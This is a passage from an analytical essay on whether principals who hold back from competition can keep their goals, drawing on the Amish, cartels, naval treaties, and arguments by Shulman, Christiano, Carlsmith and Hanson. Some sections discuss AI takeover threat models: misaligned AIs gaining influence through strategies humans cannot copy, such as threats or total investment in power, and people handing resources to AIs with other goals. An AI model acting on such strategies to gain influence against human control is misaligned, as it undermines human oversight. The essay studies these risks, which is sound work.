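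These companies may not have given up much, either. Low debt and loyal staff can be good for business over several decades, in which case foundation ownership is just a patient way of competing. Protection from takeover also leaves a company free to hold back, but its board does not always choose to. Thomsen and colleagues found that managers of loss-making companies were more likely to leave if a foundation owned the company. In September 2025 the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk, which a foundation controls, announced about 9,000 job cuts after losing ground to an American rival, Eli Lilly.

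### The Amish

The Amish, Christian communities in North America known for driving horse-drawn buggies, have no general rule against new technology. Each church district, a group of perhaps 20 to 40 families, has its own code of conduct, and its members decide which devices to allow. They give more weight to a device's effect on family and community life than to its usefulness.

The sociologist Donald Kraybill described many of these decisions in *The Riddle of Amish Culture* (1989), about the Amish of Lancaster County, Pennsylvania. Members may ride in a car but not own one, because car owners could live and work far from their neighbors. They may not have a telephone in the house, but several families can share one in an outdoor shed. They refuse electricity from the public grid and run workshop tools on compressed air. Tractors can power machines at the barn, but farmers must use horses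 in the fields, which keeps farms small and neighbors dependent on each other.

Competition does affect these decisions. In the 1960s, dairies began requiring farmers to store milk in refrigerated tanks, which normally needed grid electricity. Amish farmers who refused would have lost their main market. Church leaders in Lancaster agreed to tanks that ran on diesel engines, but they would not let the dairies collect milk on Sundays. The Amish changed as much as they needed to keep selling milk and protected what they cared about most.

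The Amish population has grown quickly even though the community limits its technology. Elizabethtown College's Young Center estimated that there were about 178,000 Amish in 2000 and 400,000 in 2024. That is growth of about 3.4 percent a year, which doubles the population roughly every 20 years. Couples often have six or more children, and about 85 percent of children join the church as adults. At those rates, a couple with six children leaves about five Amish adults, so the population would grow about two and a half times in a generation, and it would still grow if 40 percent of children left.

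In some groups, about that many do leave. *An Amish Paradox* (2010), Charles Hurst and David McConnell's study of the Holmes County settlement in Ohio, reports that the strictest groups lose the fewest people. The conservative Andy Weaver Amish lost around 3 percent of their children, while the New Order Amish, who allow more technology, lost about 40 percent. Strict rules may make a community closer, but they also make it harder to leave. Amish children finish school at about 14, and churches shun members who leave after baptism, so a low defection rate doesn't prove that everyone who stays is content.

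The Amish limit technology but not family size, so they are among the fastest-growing populations in the United States. They could not have done this without help from the society around them. Their neighbors buy their furniture and milk. Congress exempted self-employed Amish from Social Security in 1965, and in 1972 the Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after eighth grade. The United States also defends their land, although they refuse to fight for it. In Europe, where the movement began, scattered Amish families gradually joined other churches, and the last congregation merged with the Mennonites in 1937.

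Growth has also changed the Amish. Land near the largest settlements became too scarce and expensive for every son to farm, so most men there now work in shops, factories or construction. Many leave home for work every morning, which the ban on cars was meant to prevent.

### Growing richer while falling behind

Apart from the Amish, most principals who hold back alone can expect to grow more slowly than their rivals. Suppose two principals start with equal wealth. One holds back and grows at 5 percent a year, and the other grows at 8 percent:

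| Years | Slower principal's wealth (start = 1) | Faster principal's wealth | Slower principal's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 43% |
| 25 | 3.4 | 6.8 | 33% |
| 50 | 11.5 | 46.9 | 20% |
| 100 | 131.5 | 2,199.8 | 6% |

After 50 years the slower principal is more than eleven times as rich as she was at the start, but she holds about a fifth of the total wealth. The ratio of the faster principal's wealth to hers doubles roughly every 25 years, so her share keeps falling toward zero even as she gets richer.

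Whether this is a loss depends partly on her goals. If she wants a comfortable income and colleagues she likes, as the accountant does, she has more than enough, and her rival's wealth may even help her by making the things she buys cheaper. But if she wants to keep half of a valley free of buildings, her rival's wealth hurts her, because the supply of land is fixed and its price rises with the wealth of everyone who wants it. If both principals spend the same fraction of their wealth on land there, she ends up with a fifth of the valley. The same applies to gaining political influence when campaigns compete for attention, and to hiring people with a rare skill.

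Her share can also decide whether she keeps what she has. Suppose no court protects her, and she can defend herself only against an attacker less than three times as strong. If strength is proportional to wealth, the faster principal becomes three times as strong as her in year 39. Her own wealth is by then almost seven times what it was at the start, but she could lose everything. Muhammad Ali's Egypt had become much stronger in absolute terms by 1840, but four European powers could still dictate the size of its army.

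The table also holds her growth at 5 percent whatever her rival does. In many markets it would fall, because a larger rival can outbid her for staff, spread its research costs over more customers and cut its prices. If her growth falls below zero, she becomes poorer as well as smaller relative to her rival. She can ignore her falling share only while her customers stay and somebody enforces her property rights.

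If she expects that protection to fail, she should look for a replacement early. In year 10 her rival is only a third richer and might still agree to limits on what either can do to the other. By year 39 the rival could take what it wants without an agreement.

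## Whether adopting the winning strategy preserves a principal's goals

A principal who holds back while others compete usually ends up with a shrinking share of resources. She might avoid this by competing as hard as anyone now and pursuing her own goal later. An owner who wants to endow a hospital, for example, could automate her whole firm, grow as fast as her most ruthless rival, and build the hospital in thirty years. If every far-sighted principal can do this, competition will change what principals do without changing what they want. But this does not always work: Japan's Meiji reformers kept their country independent by copying the strongest states, but they gave up the samurai way of life.

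### Compete now, spend later

In 2012 Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term future, applied this argument to an extreme case. Two civilizations start spreading through an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. One wants to fill it with happy people, and the other wants only to spread as fast as possible. The second has an advantage because it diverts no resources to happiness, but Shulman argued that this advantage is small. The first can also spread at nearly full speed if it waits until there are no more galaxies to claim before it starts making people happy.

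Its probes would have to carry extra instructions about what to do at the end, which Shulman guessed might slow them by one part in a trillion. Over ten billion light-years, they would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year, or less than four light-days, and accidents along the way would make more difference.

This works only because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, which limits the probes to some billions of light-years of travel. If they could travel a trillion trillion light-years, the same handicap would leave the slower probes a trillion light-years behind, and the faster ones would take almost everything.

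The civilization's goal also has to stay intact during the journey, as probes build more probes many times over. Shulman expected far fewer copying errors than in biology, because computers can compare several copies of their instructions and correct any that differ. He also thought patience would be easier to program into a probe than to find in a person.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

Mathematicians use a "strategy-stealing" argument to prove that the second player in certain symmetric games cannot have a winning strategy. If the second player had one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy herself. Jessica Taylor proved a related result for larger groups in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games* (2017). In a unit-sum game, the players' shares add up to one whatever they do. Taylor's games are also symmetric, so if two players swapped actions,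 they would swap shares.

Suppose 75 of 100 players form a coalition against the other 25. The coalition can split into three groups of 25, each following the same strategy as the 25 opponents. By symmetry, all four groups expect equal shares, so the coalition expects three-quarters of the total. Each group needs to coordinate only as well as the opponents do. By the same reasoning, a coalition of 99 players against one can expect 99 percent.

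The guarantee is weaker if the numbers don't divide evenly. A coalition with just under 75 percent of the players can form only two full groups, so it can be sure of only two-thirds, and in some games it cannot get more.

Minorities have no such guarantee. In another of Taylor's games, everyone picks an option, and those who picked the most popular one divide the total. If 51 of 100 players secretly agree to pick the same randomly chosen option out of 1,000, the other 49 can expect less than a thousandth of the total between them. So a single owner in a market of a hundred cannot rely on the theorem, although a large majority of owners with similar goals could.

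Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) applied this reasoning to AI. The assumption is that for any strategy an AI with its own goals could use to influence the long-run future, an equally large group of humans has a comparable strategy that gains them as much influence. If humans control 99 percent of the world's resources and such AIs control 1 percent, humans should then end up with about 99 percent of the influence. That influence has to be flexible, meaning humans can decide later how to use it, because people don't yet know what they want in the long run.

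Christiano treats the assumption as a plausible default and lists eleven ways it could fail. He thinks the most important is that people might be able to build smart AI systems but not ones that share their goals. Someone who wants to fill the universe with paperclips could then gain by building a smart AI that wants the same, but nobody with another goal could copy the move. Several of his other exceptions would remain even if AI systems were faithful:

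| What a rival can do | Why others may be unable to copy it |
|---|---|
| Threaten to release a plague | They need people to stay alive, and the rival may not |
| Convert people to its cause | Some goals are easier to argue for than others |
| Threaten to destroy everything unless it gets half | They care too much about what would be lost |
| Use technology that risks a catastrophe | They care whether the world survives |
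| Build large organizations around a simple target | Their own goals are harder to measure |
| Spend everything on future influence | They also want to live well now |

The last of these can be large even without threats or violence. If humans put a tenth of their 99 percent into gaining influence and the AI systems put in all of their 1 percent, the AI systems make about 9 percent of the total investment in influence.

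Another difficulty, Taylor points out, is that the best way to gain resources depends on a player's position. A firm that owns the only port in a region cannot show an inland rival how to gain resources without a port. The rival has to work out what the port owner would do if it were inland, and nobody has a general method for that.

A principal also can't always wait to see which strategy wins. If the best strategy is to strike first, a rival that copies it afterward is too late. A principal with foresight could think of striking first without seeing anyone do it, but her goals may still give her a reason not to.

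Suppose two principals each want to rule the world. Both value ruling it at 10 and its destruction at 0. The ruthless one values the other's rule at 0, but the caring one values the ruthless one's rule at 7, because people would still be alive. Either can launch an attack with a 60 percent chance of victory and a 40 percent chance of destroying the world. If neither attacks, each has a 50 percent chance of ruling it.

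The caring principal moves first. Attacking is worth 6 to her. If she waits, her rival will attack, because attacking is worth 6 to him and waiting only 5. She would then have a 60 percent chance of living under his rule, so waiting is worth 4.2 to her. Surrendering at once is worth 7, so she surrenders, although she has the same weapon and foresight as he does. Taylor's theorem doesn't apply here because an attack can destroy what they are fighting over.

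### Making sure successors want the same thing

Writers on the future of AI ask whether values and competition will "decouple," meaning that competition will stop affecting which goals survive. Values affect success, since people who enjoy hard work tend to do better than people who enjoy leisure. One argument for decoupling is that a far-sighted person who enjoys leisure can see this too, so she can work just as hard now and rest when she has won.

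The problem with that reply is that she has to make sure whoever holds her resources later still wants what she wants. Her future self is one such successor, since twenty years of hard work might change what she wants. Some people give to charity while they are young because they worry they will lose the desire to. A principal that doesn't care what its successors want can skip such precautions, so it can open branches faster, delegate more freely, and try new kinds of AI before anyone understands them.

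Suppose two principals start with equal wealth and would otherwise grow at the same rate. Whenever they hand over control, the careful one spends 2 percent of her wealth on making sure that her successors share her goal. The careless one spends nothing, and each time a tenth of the wealth still serving his goal passes to people who want something else. The total is then divided as follows:

| Handovers | Serving the careful principal's goal | Serving the careless principal's goal | Serving other goals |
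|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 20 | 40% | 7% | 53% |
| 100 | 12% | less than 0.01% | 88% |

After 100 handovers, the careless principal's goal has almost vanished, so it does worse than the careful one's. The wealth goes to people with a changing mixture of goals who are all willing to pass on power without checking. Foresight alone doesn't help the careful principal. She can see that checking reduces her share, but if she stops, she will lose her goal even faster.

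Checking often brings a competitive benefit, though this example assumes it brings none. A company that inspects its branches may catch fraud, and a movement that trains its members well may keep more of them. The Amish work hard to pass on their way of life, and they are growing much faster than the population around them. Principals who take care that their successors resemble them also end up with more such successors, which favors some care over none.

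So competition probably favors a moderate amount of checking that depends on conditions. When a new technology or territory opens up, a principal who delays a year can lose most of the available gains, so carelessness brings the greatest advantage at a time when successors' behavior is also harder to predict. A careful principal loses less by taking her time when there is little left to claim.

### Rivals who gain nothing from an agreement

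In his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two problems that he thinks people often confuse. Some contests, such as arms races, resemble the prisoner's dilemma, and both sides would gain from agreeing on limits. In other contests, one side is weaker because of what it values, and its rival doesn't want to change the outcome.

Carlsmith's main example of the second problem is a principal he calls a "locust," which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust would burn a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, while someone who wants paperclips would rather not, because that galaxy could have become paperclips. Carlsmith later regretted the name because it makes such principals sound like pests, and suggested "power maximizer" instead.

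The difference shows up in a simple race. Suppose two settlers each own land worth 50, and an empty valley worth 100 lies between them. They race for it by using up their own land, and they divide the valley in proportion to what each has used. Suppose also that a locust always uses everything it has, while an ordinary settler uses whatever amount leaves her with the most land:

| | She uses up | Her rival uses up | She ends up with |
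|---|---|---|---|
| They agree to divide the valley equally | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| She races an ordinary settler | 25 | 25 | 75 |
| She races a locust | 21 | 50 | 59 |

Two ordinary settlers each lose 25 by racing, a loss they can avoid by agreeing not to race. The locust would refuse an equal division because it takes about 71 percent of the valley by racing. If a settler copied the locust and used up all her land, she would get half the valley but end up with only 50 in total.

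She might still offer the locust three-quarters of the valley to leave her alone. It would get more of the valley than it could by racing, and she would have 75 instead of 59. So an agreement can prevent some of the waste even with a locust. But the locust would then have far more to use up in the next race, and if she makes a similar bargain each time, her share of the total will keep falling.

Shulman's argument implies a limit to how long this can continue. When only one valley is left, a principal who wants to use land has no reason to burn it for speed, and she can cut back on burning well before then. How much land she has left depends on how much extra speed was worth in the earlier races.

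Spending more resources on expansion might bring little advantage in space. A probe traveling at 99.9 percent of the speed of light needs about three and a half times as much energy as an equally heavy one traveling at 99 percent. The faster probe reaches a galaxy a million light-years away about 9,000 years sooner, on a trip of roughly a million years. But a locust could also spend its resources on more probes instead of faster ones, so comparing single probes doesn't settle how much the extra spending is worth.

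A commenter on Carlsmith's talk puts the chance that defenders have the advantage in space at about 80 percent. Attackers have to send their forces across enormous distances, so whoever reaches a galaxy first may be able to hold it with a small part of its resources. The commenter estimates that leaving locusts unrestrained would then lose only about 20 percent of the future's value on average. This is a guess, and it might not hold if the most efficient structures in space are too large to dodge an attack, or if a reckless principal finds a way to start a chain reaction that destroys everything.

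A defensive advantage protects what a principal already holds, but it also makes arriving first more important. If the first arrival can keep a galaxy forever, a lead of 9,000 years determines who owns it. Anyone who spends those years thinking about what to do with the galaxy could lose it to a rival.

Carlsmith worries about reflection partly because principals who stop to ask whether a method causes suffering may lose to rivals who never ask, even if those rivals would have rejected the method had they thought about it. In the hopeful argument, principals put off such thinking until after the contest. That is sensible for deciding how to use a galaxy, but not for deciding whether to use a weapon or create billions of suffering workers during the contest.

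Moral constraints create a similar problem. If a principal's goals include not lying, stealing or exploiting people, she fails at them when she adopts a strategy that requires any of these, and she cannot make up for it later. But honesty can help her compete by making others more willing to deal with her. Carlsmith also considers the argument that free societies have competed well over the past hundred years, but he thinks this record is too short and covers too few kinds of government to show that no harsher system could beat them.

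The accountant has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. She wants to work with people, so if she automated for twenty years and hired staff afterward, she would spend those twenty years without what she wanted. Another comment on the talk attributes much of this disagreement to two meanings of "values." The word can mean a goal that is separate from the way someone reaches it, such as making paperclips, or a way of living, as in a traditional culture. A principal can set a goal aside for a while, but setting aside a way of living means giving it up, at least for that time.

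Carlsmith admits the locust example is slightly unfair, because he chose the rival that others would find hardest to match. Such a principal may never arise. But he thinks competition pushes everyone somewhat in that direction, since a principal who comes to enjoy expansion for its own sake gains a small advantage over one who sees it as a chore.

He isn't certain that a world of locusts would be worthless, either. The locusts would need intelligence to build spaceships and fight each other, and consciousness may come with intelligence. He still thinks the best futures would require preventing locust-like principals from arising or growing too strong. This frightens him, because whoever had the power to do it could also impose tyranny or stop all change.

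### Selection for patience and for growth

The economist Robin Hanson expects competition to constrain people's goals more than Shulman does. In *Long Views Are Competitive*, he argues that the further ahead a principal looks, the less freedom she has in what she wants. Someone who cares only about the next 24 hours can skip work and meals and betray her friends, while someone who cares about the next ten years has to earn a living and keep her friends. Similarly, a firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals will probably survive the year but may not survive for decades.

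A slower principal's share keeps falling, so even a tiny handicap becomes decisive if it lasts long enough. Shulman's civilization avoids this only because its handicap is very small and its race ends.

In *On Evolved Values* (2021), Hanson predicts that selection will eventually lead our distant descendants, whether biological or artificial, to value having descendants directly. People inherited a jumble of habits and desires, such as a taste for sugar and a wish for status, because these helped their ancestors have descendants. Such desires can mislead people when conditions change, whereas someone who simply and consciously wanted more descendants could work out what to do in any environment.

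Hanson thinks this holds under almost any government. If a state decides who may reproduce, selection will favor whoever is best at winning the state's approval. The only escape he sees is to stop evolution altogether, which would need a strong government over the whole civilization. He thinks such a civilization might slowly decline while keeping its old values, and that it could still lose to a civilization from elsewhere. He allows that having the most descendants might also serve another goal in some circumstances, though perhaps not for long.

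Hanson's prediction and the hopeful argument imply the same behavior during the contest. A patient principal who wants happy people and one who wants only growth would both save, expand and defend themselves. Selection can favor the second over the first only if the first one's goal interferes with her planning or she starts spending before the contest ends. Hanson's conclusion is therefore strongest if competition never ends. If it does end, as Shulman expects, the goals principals hold at that point determine how they use what they have won.

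Few principals today are as patient as either argument requires. *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe* points out that investments have long earned more than the economy's rate of growth. A family, church or nation that kept reinvesting its returns could have bought an ever larger share of the world, yet hardly any have done so. Hanson considers three explanations:

- Genes still set people's priorities. A child carries half of each parent's genes, so parents may value a benefit to a child half as much as the same benefit to themselves. With 28 years between generations, this amounts to discounting the future by about 2.5 percent a year.
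- People are bad at long-term planning. Very large projects usually run late and over budget, and the people in charge of a large fund can waste or steal it.
- Cultures have not yet learned how to plan far ahead in general, though they manage it in a few areas. Religions, for example, put great effort into teaching children and winning converts.

Hanson leans toward the third. In *Long Views Are Coming*, he predicts that competition will eventually produce organizations that can plan over very long periods, and that these will dominate. One obstacle is that long-term planners are hard to hold accountable. An official may lose her job if her five-year plan fails, but someone who writes a fifty-year plan will have retired before anyone knows whether it worked. Hanson would welcome patient organizations because they would at least stop neglecting the future, but he has some misgivings about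 giving power to organizations whose preferences differ from those of people alive at the time.

If he is right, selection favors patience itself. The hopeful argument would then hold only for the goals of patient principals. An owner who wants a comfortable life for herself and her children will spend most of her wealth within a few decades, and her goals will have little influence on what happens afterward.

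### What faithful AI delegates change

A parent who can't fight can still protect her children by hiring a security guard, who uses his strength for her goal. Carlsmith uses this example to explain how human values might stay competitive even if human workers do not. If AI systems faithfully serve their principals, a principal can leave the strategy to her AI, which could study a ruthless rival and work out how to do equally well from her position. That would reduce the difficulty Taylor identified, unless the rival keeps its plans secret.

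Faithful AI could also make it much cheaper to keep a goal fixed. If the careful principal in the earlier table spent only 0.01 percent of her wealth at each handover instead of 2 percent, her goal would still have 49.8 percent of the total after 100 handovers, instead of 12 percent. Error-correcting copies help, but an exact copy preserves a goal only while the principal keeps using the same system. When she replaces it with a better design, she has to check whether the new system has the same goal. She can't simply move the goal across, because present-day AI systems don't keep their goals in a separate part.

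Even with a faithful AI, a user's own judgment may put her at a disadvantage. In a comment on Christiano's essay, the computer engineer Wei Dai argued that if the AI defers to her short-term wishes, it will go along with her mistakes, including her failure to understand subtle strategies, and a rival AI without such a user can exploit them. But if it overrides her for the sake of her long-term success, she has to trust it with decisions she cannot understand.

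Christiano replied that he had in mind a wish something like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want," rather than one as narrow as an instruction to start a car company. The AI would choose the methods and leave its user in control of the results. Dai objected that some of Christiano's earlier writing had described much narrower wishes, such as scheduling an appointment, and that Christiano seemed to rely on narrow wishes to show that AI was safe and on broad ones to show that it was competitive. Christiano answered that the earlier writing described systems used in training, and that the AI people deployed would draw on a smarter AI's knowledge of which resources were useful.

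Christiano did worry that even if people know how to build faithful AI, some might hand their resources to an AI with other goals because it seems like a good idea at the time. That AI would then gain influence for its goals without having to defeat anyone.

A faithful AI adviser cannot make all goals equally easy to pursue. It can tell a principal how a ruthless rival would win, but she may refuse to do the same if it involves lying or risking millions of lives. If she needs clean air and food, her AI has to protect them, while a rival that needs only electricity has less to defend. In a contest over who rules the world, a perfect adviser would therefore tell a principal who cares about these things to surrender.

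### When the hopeful argument holds

A principal can adopt the winning strategy and keep her goal if all of these conditions hold:

- She can postpone the goal, and the winning strategy doesn't damage what she cares about in the meantime.
- She can tell what the strategy is early enough to use it, and she starts from a position where it works.
- She can hand over control, to people or to AI, without losing the goal or paying much more than her rivals do.
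- Nobody can gain by threatening or destroying things that she values and they do not.
- The contest ends, or slows down, before small handicaps add up, and she can then keep what she has won without spending most of it on defense.

The owner who wants to endow a hospital comes close to meeting these conditions. Sick people will still need a hospital in thirty years, courts protect her money, and a well-written trust deed can bind whoever manages the money after her. She also plans to stop competing at a set time, so it doesn't matter if a rival who never spends anything eventually grows larger. The main risk is that running an automated firm for thirty years will change her mind.

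The accountant fails the first condition because she wants colleagues during the years when competing would require her to do without them. Faithful AI would not help, however well it managed the firm. To keep her goal, she has to hold back from competing this way, either alone for as long as her clients allow it or together with her rivals.

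## Agreements to hold back, and how they fail

The accountant and her rivals could promise one another to keep their staff. In a one-time prisoner's dilemma, none of them would have an incentive to honor that promise. But firms in the same town compete year after year, so an owner who breaks her word this year may lose out when her rivals respond the next.

### When repeated dealing sustains restraint

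Suppose two principals play a prisoner's dilemma in every period. Each earns 3 if both hold back and 1 if both compete. A principal who cheats by competing while the other holds back earns 5, and the other earns 0. They agree to hold back until one of them cheats, and then to compete forever. Each principal values a payoff of 1 next period at *d* today, and the same payoff a period later at *d*².

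Holding back forever is worth

3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3/(1 − *d*).

Cheating earns 5 once and 1 in every later period, which is worth

5 + *d*/(1 − *d*).

Holding back is at least as good if

*d* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The top of the fraction is what she gains by cheating, and the bottom is how far her payoff falls when the punishment starts.

The weight *d* is lower for a principal who is impatient or who might not be in business next period. An owner who discounts the future at 10 percent a year, and whose rivals respond once a year, has a *d* of about 0.91. If there is also a 30 percent chance that her bank will close her firm within the year, her *d* is about 0.64. In either case, she would keep the agreement if cheating were discovered after one period.

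If cheating goes unseen for four periods, the cheater earns 5 in each of them. Holding back is then worthwhile only if *d*⁴ is at least 0.5, so *d* must be at least 0.84. The owner with a secure firm would still keep her word, but the one in trouble with her bank would not.

Both calculations assume that the victim can still respond. Suppose instead that cheating has a chance *q* of removing the rival for good, after which the cheat earns 5 in every period. If the rival survives, both compete forever. The condition becomes

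*d*(1 − *q*) ≥ 0.5.

| What happens after cheating | Smallest *d* that sustains restraint |
|---|---|
| The rival responds after one period | 0.50 |
| The rival responds after four periods | 0.84 |
| 20% chance that the rival is gone, otherwise it responds after one period | 0.63 |
| 40% chance that the rival is gone, otherwise it responds after one period | 0.83 |
| 50% chance or more that the rival is gone | None below 1 |

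The last row matters for contests in which early gains compound. A railway that undercuts its rivals takes some of this month's freight, but the rivals still have their track and engines next month. In other contests, a competitor can use this year's gain to grow faster next year. Suppose a cheat and its rival start out equally strong, the cheat's strength relative to the rival's grows 20 percent per period, and the rival can punish the cheat only while the cheat is less than twice as strong. The cheat is 1.7 times as strong after three periods, when the rival can still punish it, and 2.1 times as strong after four, when the rival no longer can. A four-period delay in discovery would otherwise only call for more patience, but here it makes *q* equal to 1.

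More patience doesn't help in that case. If cheating is certain to remove her rival, a principal with a *d* of 0.9 gets 50 from cheating and 30 from holding back. With a *d* of 0.5, she gets 10 from cheating and 6 from holding back. She cheats either way, and she gains more from it when she is more patient.

Principals in such a contest can still try to make cheating less profitable or less decisive. If cheating earned 4 instead of 5, anyone with a *d* of at least 0.67 would hold back even at a *q* of one-half. A principal might also lower *q* by keeping enough in reserve to survive a surprise and respond.

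Larger groups are harder to hold together. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) describes the standard case, in which *n* firms share a monopoly's profit equally. A firm that cuts its price slightly takes the whole market for one period, after which competition eliminates everyone's profit. Firms hold back only if *d*, the weight they give next period's profit relative to this period's, is at least 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.5 for two firms, 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten.

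A known end date can also destroy an agreement. If both principals know which period is the last, they will compete in it, because nobody can punish them afterward. They then have nothing to lose by competing in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so they compete from the start. Principals who didn't look that far ahead might have held back for years.

Even a high *d* doesn't guarantee restraint, because competing forever is still an equilibrium. For restraint to hold, principals must also expect it from one another, as in a coordination game.

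### Price wars without a cheat

The principals above eventually find out who cheated, but the firms that Edward Green and Robert Porter (1984) studied see only the market price. A low price might mean that a rival has secretly sold more, or only that customers are buying less. To deter cheating, firms have to respond to a low price with a price war, even when everyone has kept the agreement.

For example, suppose the price drops in 10 percent of periods if both firms hold back and in 60 percent if one of them cheats. With the payoffs above and a *d* of 0.9, a price war has to last at least four periods to deter cheating. Neither firm then cheats, but the price still drops sometimes, so the firms spend about 29 percent of their time in price wars.

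Economists have tested this theory on the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of American railways. Its three to five members carried grain from Chicago to the Atlantic coast, set official freight rates and gave each railway a share of the traffic. This was legal until 1887. Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used weekly figures from 1880 to 1886 to test whether shifts in cost and demand alone could explain prices. He rejected that explanation in favor of one in which the railways switched between collusion and competition.

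Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, re-estimated Porter's model. Publications from the time reported that the cartel was holding in 203 of the 328 weeks studied. Freight rates were about 44 percent higher in those weeks, after allowing for the season, the amount shipped and changes in the railways' lines and membership. Porter distrusted the reports and used the model to classify the weeks instead. In the re-estimate, this method gives 246 weeks of collusion.

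Ellison's *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee* (1994) found some support for Green and Porter's account of what started the price wars. Unexpected changes in demand explained more than signs of actual cheating, such as one railway carrying an unusually large share of the grain, which explained little. Mariuzzo and Walsh reached a similar result when they compared the price wars with traders' mistaken forecasts of grain prices in New York.

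This famous railway cartel is a poor guide to others because it was the least stable in Levenstein and Suslow's collection of case studies. Its agreements lasted 1.7 years on average. *The JEC Revisited* compares it with the cartel of express companies in the same period, which never broke down. The express companies were all creditors, whereas the railways had large debts, and a firm that may soon fail has less reason to protect future profits.

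### How long cartels last

Average cartel duration ranged from 3.7 to 10 years across the studies that Levenstein and Suslow reviewed. Of 42 international cartels that American or European authorities prosecuted in the 1990s, many collapsed after a year, about twice as many lasted four to six years, and a few survived for decades. These samples leave out undiscovered cartels. About three-fifths of new American firms close within five years, so cartels are not obviously more fragile than young companies.

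Cheating ended few of the cartels that historians have studied closely, though it gets most of the attention in theory. Across 50 periods of collusion in 19 industries, entry by outsiders ended just over a third, disputes over the terms about a quarter, war 15 percent, and legal action slightly more than 10 percent. Cheating ended three of the 50 periods. In broader surveys, cheating and disagreement together account for between 24 and 59 percent of breakdowns, but these surveys don't separate the two.

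Successful cartels work hard to prevent cheating. Citric acid producers, who fixed prices from 1991 to 1995, shared their sales figures every month. A company that sold more than its quota had to buy acid the following year from one that had fallen short of its quota. Companies therefore gained little by cheating, and the others did not need a price war to punish it.

Levenstein and Suslow (2011), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, found that cartels with a plan for handling changes in demand were significantly less likely to break up, while those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to break up. Retaliation might cause the breakup, or members might retaliate because the agreement is already failing. The study also found that how long a cartel lasted depended on individual firms' discount rates but little on market interest rates. They later described financial weakness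 as an important cause of breakup, which agrees with the comparison between railways and express companies.

Outsiders are harder to control, because the high price that rewards the members also attracts newcomers. Some cartels invite a newcomer to join, and others try to ruin it. British shipping cartels typically halved their prices for about three months on the routes a newcomer had chosen. Marshall, Marx and Samkharadze (2025) point out that driving out an outsider also leaves cartel members fewer opportunities to cheat in secret, and they find support for this in cases that the European Commission prosecuted.

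The bromine cartel broke down as the model with *q* would predict, although war removed the rival from the market rather than the firm that cheated. Dow Chemical had agreed to leave certain regions to German producers. When the First World War stopped German exports, Dow saw that the Germans could no longer punish it and began selling in their regions.

### Liquor on television

American distillers agreed through their trade association not to advertise on radio from 1936 or on television from 1948. Prohibition had ended only in 1933, and they did not want to give its supporters a new grievance. They also saved the money they would have spent on any commercials that only took customers from one another.

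No distiller could break the agreement secretly, since a commercial works only if people see it. Distillers also had little to gain by breaking it, because the major networks refused to carry liquor commercials. But brewers and winemakers had never joined the agreement. They advertised on television while Americans drank less and less liquor during the 1980s and early 1990s, and distillers came to see the agreement as a handicap.

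In June 1996, Seagram, one of the largest distillers, advertised its Crown Royal whisky on a television station in Corpus Christi, Texas. The other distillers did not punish it, and that November their association dropped its ban on television advertising. The ban had lasted for decades because members lost little by following it. Once they seemed to be losing more, nothing else kept them from dropping it.

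The major networks kept refusing liquor commercials. NBC agreed to accept them in December 2001 but reversed its decision about three months later, after politicians and health groups objected. The networks had their own reasons to refuse, so their refusal did not depend on the distillers' promises to one another.

### Limits on battleships

In February 1922, five naval powers signed a treaty in Washington that limited their largest warships. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons of battleships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. They also agreed to start almost no new battleships for ten years, and they scrapped many that they had or were building.

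The treaty had no inspectors. But a battleship took years to build in a shipyard that foreigners could often observe, so rivals had time to build their own, and one extra ship was unlikely to win a war. Governments did cheat in ways harder to see. Italy, for example, built cruisers well above the limit of 10,000 tons.

Much of the competition moved to ships that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did not fully cover. The treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not the number a country could have, so navies built many cruisers close to the maximum size. Britain, the United States and Japan closed this gap in a second treaty, signed in London in 1930.

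Japan ended the agreement openly. Many of its naval officers thought 60 percent of the American or British tonnage was too little for Japan's safety, and they resented the lower status it implied. Japan asked for equality, the United States and Britain refused, and in December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice the treaty required. The limits expired at the end of 1936. The next year Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed, and hid the work behind screens.

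The limits ended in a dispute over shares, as many cartels do. They had also restrained the United States, the country with the most capacity to build. In 1940 Congress approved a fleet that Japan could not match, which would soon leave Japan in a worse relative position than the one it had rejected.

### The chemical industry's code

The American chemical industry's trade association started a program called Responsible Care in October 1989. In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so careful companies suffered for the conduct of careless ones.

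The association required its members to adopt ten principles and more than a hundred management practices. But companies set their own targets for reducing pollution and graded their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The association could expel a company that persistently broke the rules but had never done so.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested the program with records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, then compared each plant with others of its size in the same line of business. Member companies were larger, better known and dirtier than the rest. They improved no faster than companies outside the program, and in some estimates more slowly.

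The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, the gap between members and outsiders was no longer statistically significant, but few companies joined or left, so this comparison is less informative. Members may also have reported their emissions more accurately. The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, members kept improving at their earlier pace, while companies outside the program improved faster than before, possibly because the program drew public attention to them.

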